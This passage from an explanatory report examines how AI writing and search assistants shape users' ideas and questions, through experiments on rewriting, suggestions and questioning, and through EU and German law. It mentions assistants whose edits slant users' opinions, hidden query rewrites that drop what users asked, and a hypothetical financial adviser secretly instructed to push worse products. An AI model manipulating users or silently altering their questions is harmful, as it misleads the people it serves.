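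*Partnering with Generative AI* combined writing an idea first with different kinds of AI help. In its first experiment, 486 people in the United Kingdom proposed new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. Three groups began by writing a short idea. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea in one go for one group, offered suggestions to another, and asked the third questions. A fourth group chatted freely with the model, and a fifth worked alone. Four specialists from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. The researchers measured variety by how far each idea's embedding was from the average of the others in its group.

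| Kind of help | Quality | Variety | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| One-shot rewrite | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

The one-shot rewrite produced the best ideas but the least variety. Questions also improved quality, without reducing variety, while suggestions did not clearly improve quality. Between people's first and final ideas, variety rose by 0.07 with questions, but fell by 0.03 with suggestions and 0.09 with the rewrite. Writing an idea first therefore did not prevent homogenisation, although a fuller draft might have preserved more variety than an idea of about ten words.

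A closer look at 20 conversations from each group suggests why. Ninety per cent of people who received a rewrite accepted it without developing it further. Most people in the suggestion group added nothing, or only details the AI had already proposed. People who answered questions developed more of the idea themselves. One proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned from the assistant that the cameras work in low light, and turned the idea into a personal security system.

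The assistant in that group also supplied facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields, so its questions alone may not explain the benefit. People found it about as demanding to answer the questions as to work alone, whereas the rewrite saved them a good deal of work.

Suggestions did not reduce variety in the second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students. Ideas in the suggestion group were much more varied than those from one-shot rewriting and about as varied as those from ordinary chat. The researchers think people used the suggestions as inspiration because they had to identify a real need themselves. Suggestions still did not improve quality compared with working without AI. Questions again improved quality, but the ideas were less varied than those from ordinary chat. Which kind of help is better therefore seems to depend on the task. Neither task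 involved forming a question about public policy.

The researchers propose that writing tools begin with a short stage in which the assistant only asks questions, such as what the writer wants to claim and who will read it, but they did not test this in a writing tool. The questions could frustrate people who came to the tool because they couldn't yet put their thoughts into words, like those in Xie and Qi's study who didn't know what to say to an open-ended chat box. A tool that asks for the resident's question should at least let her say she doesn't have one.

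### Two assistants with different roles

Another approach keeps the suggestions but takes them from more than one source. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* describes a writing experiment in which people wrote short essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. Claude and ChatGPT were randomly assigned to the two roles.

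The researchers extracted the main points of each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Two assistants seem to have preserved the variety of ideas while improving the essays about as much as one did, but the difference in similarity between one and two assistants could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The differences are also small, and only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays.

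More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants. One complained that the competing suggestions left them "less focused and less sure about my direction". The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the benefit came from having two models or from giving them different roles. A single assistant that raised counterarguments might do as well. Using models from two companies would not remove a lean that both share, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that such models often lean the same way.

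In a companion experiment, people practised maths problems with AI help and then solved similar ones without it. Those who had practised with both an AI tutor and AI classmates who made mistakes got about 65 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for those who had only the tutor, but the difference was not significant. Researchers could use the same design to test whether practising with an assistant makes people better at forming questions without it.

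### Showing the rewritten query

After the resident sends her message, an assistant could show her the search it plans to run. She might see "fracking well water contamination" below her question, "Is it safe to let them drill near us?", with a button to edit the search. The display could also list what the rewrite left out, such as her doubt about her neighbour's claim, so that she could restore it before the assistant ran the search.

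This proposal follows from the experiments on hidden rewriting, but they did not test it. They don't show whether people would notice a bad rewrite or know how to correct it.

The main drawback of asking users to confirm rewritten queries is that it takes their attention. Assistants often send several queries for one message, and few people would want to check them all just to find out when a permit hearing starts. An assistant could instead ask for confirmation only when a rewrite drops a condition or adds a subject the user never mentioned.

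A test would first record what everyone wanted to know, then randomly show the rewrites to some people and hide them from others. Researchers would need to compare the evidence each person received with their original question. Counting edits would not be enough because, as with override rates, a person who changes nothing may have received a good rewrite or may not have read it.

### Help with judging the results

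A search assistant can also help people evaluate what they find instead of answering for them. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested such an assistant with 261 people who had to decide whether a medical treatment works. One group saw ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The third saw the same summary but could consult the assistant, which asked about their reasoning and taught them to check sources.

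| | Search results only | With wrong AI summary | With wrong AI summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average number of queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The copilot group did nine points better than the group with only the summary, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The copilot also didn't significantly increase the number of searches or pages viewed. People talked to it for about three minutes on average, in a study the researchers expected to take seven minutes, and this may have left them less willing to open the results. People who opened a result answered correctly more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

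Some participants valued being made to think, but others wanted an answer, and one said the copilot "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". A copilot might work better if it had access to users' searches, which this one did not, or if it gave an answer along with ways to check it. The experiment fixed the medical question in advance, so it tested how well people judged evidence, not how well they decided what to ask.

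### The German ruling on autocomplete

Courts have dealt with suggestions that harm a named person. According to Jones Day's *Two Interesting German Decisions on Internet Law* (2013), a German nutrition and cosmetics company and its founder sued Google over the suggestions that appeared with the founder's name, including "Betrug" (fraud). Two lower courts rejected the claim, reasoning that autocomplete only analysed what users searched for and did not itself convey a message.

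The Federal Court of Justice disagreed on May 14, 2013. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary from Stanford University, explains that the court treated Google as a creator of content because autocomplete makes something new out of users' behaviour. Google therefore could not rely on the legal protection for companies that only pass on other people's information.

The court also limited Google's liability. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a search company does not generally have to check suggestions in advance, but must act once someone tells it about an unlawful one. When the case returned to Cologne, the court there found that Google had met this duty for "Betrug" by quickly removing the suggestion.

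This remedy works for a person who can see a damaging suggestion and complain about it, but it does much less about how suggestions frame questions. The suggestion "fracking near drinking water" violates nobody's personal rights, even if it steers the resident away from asking about royalties. If the list leaves out who pays to seal the wells, the resident has no suggestion to report. The rule also gives companies a reason to remove harmless suggestions about people, since keeping an unlawful suggestion carries more legal risk than removing a lawful one.

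### Manipulation and human oversight in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans some forms of manipulation. The ban has several conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
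- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A financial adviser with a hidden instruction to promote worse products could meet all four conditions. An ordinary writing assistant that shifts users' opinions slightly towards gun control probably would not, because its suggestions are visible, its bias may be an unintended result of training, and a small change of opinion is hard to describe as significant harm. The conditions keep the law from banning ordinary persuasion, but they also exclude most of the influence that researchers have measured.

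Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, which include some AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on AI, and disregard or reverse its output. But someone can understand a recommendation and be free to reject it without learning that the system also chose the question it answers.

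Oversight duties do not apply yet because the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into certain products covered by EU safety laws. A search box or general writing tool is normally in neither group.

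### What companies have to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency rules, has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Companies must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI. Guidance from July (European Commission, 2026) applies this duty to chatbots but not to text auto-completion or to searches that do not generate or modify content. The resident would get a notice from the chat assistant, but the rule would not require one from a conventional search box or a tool that finishes her sentences.

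Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. The European Commission's guidance excludes very short outputs, such as single words, and actions that people are not meant to see, such as a web request. A hidden search query would therefore probably need no mark, even if it changed the resident's question, though courts could interpret the article differently.

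Editing tools are exempt from marking if they only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the text or its meaning. Correcting a comma therefore needs no mark. Changing a claim that the benefits of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that they do would be hard to defend as standard editing. Turning "I'm not sure" into a firm objection is less clear, and the company that makes the tool would have a commercial interest in calling it a minor edit.

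From December 2, 2026, the marking rule also covers systems that were already on the market before August 2, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But a mark shows only that AI generated or altered a text, not what the writer first said or how the AI changed it.

### Whether edited posts fall outside the law

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* presents the study of edited posts as evidence of a legal gap. In the study itself, Tsirtsis and colleagues argue more cautiously that existing laws are unlikely to prevent the harm and that it is unclear whether judges would apply several of the relevant provisions.

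They are right on the central point that no provision they examine requires a writing tool to preserve a user's opinion, or its maker to measure whether edits lean one way. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a general tool for editing posts has no such purpose. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Study: AI Can Sway Voter Behavior* describes research that similarly concluded that EU law addresses this kind of bias only as a by-product of other aims.

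But "outside current regulation" is too strong. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss the ban on manipulation, which could apply if a company deliberately used a deceptive tool to cause serious harm. The marking rule, which they mention only in a footnote, also covers edits that substantially change a text's meaning. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it entered into force on August 1, 2024, with different parts applying at different times.

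The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is the law most likely to cover slanted editing. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. They also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit would qualify, partly because it need not be false or misleading, and they call for research to establish that such edits cause harm. The law's wording gives some reason to be less pessimistic. It covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a regulator would not need proof that edits had already changed an election. It also doesn't require that harm to civic discourse come from false statements. A regulator could reasonably ask X to assess the slant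 of its "Explain this post" button, or ask Google to do the same for autocomplete.

The gap is clearer when the writing program is separate from the platform. If the resident edits a post in such a program and pastes it into a social network, the platform did not provide the editor, and the editor's maker may not run a platform. Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues point to opposition from large technology companies, although one report they cite is about a €120 million fine on X for breaching the Digital Services Act.

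### Who decides what counts as balance

Rules or designs that force people to consider other views also have drawbacks. Someone who wants a pharmacy's opening hours does not need a discussion of assumptions, and a person with a deadline may switch to an assistant that answers directly. Added steps can also reduce checking, as they may have done for the copilot users who opened fewer results. These steps make more sense for open questions with important consequences than for every search.

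Requiring balance creates a different problem, because someone has to choose what to balance. A rule requiring both sides of the fracking debate might produce one paragraph on water and one on jobs, and still leave out the cost of sealing the wells. Giving equal space to supporters of a medical treatment that does not work would mislead patients. Broader search results shifted people's beliefs in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, which is a reason to consider broadening results but also to be careful about who controls them.

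Companies already have this power, as X's guideline for Grok shows. A government that wrote a guideline for every assistant could have a wider effect, and users who disagreed would have fewer alternatives. Even a well-meant rule could make everyone's questions more alike.

Procedural rules avoid some of this danger because they don't require an official to decide which question about fracking is the right one. A law could require companies to publish the instructions they give their assistants, keep the user's original words beside each rewritten query, and test whether their tools favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's imbalance to one guideline because X had released its instructions. But published instructions don't reveal bias that comes from training. To measure how that bias affects real users, researchers would need companies to run randomised tests or let outsiders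 run them.
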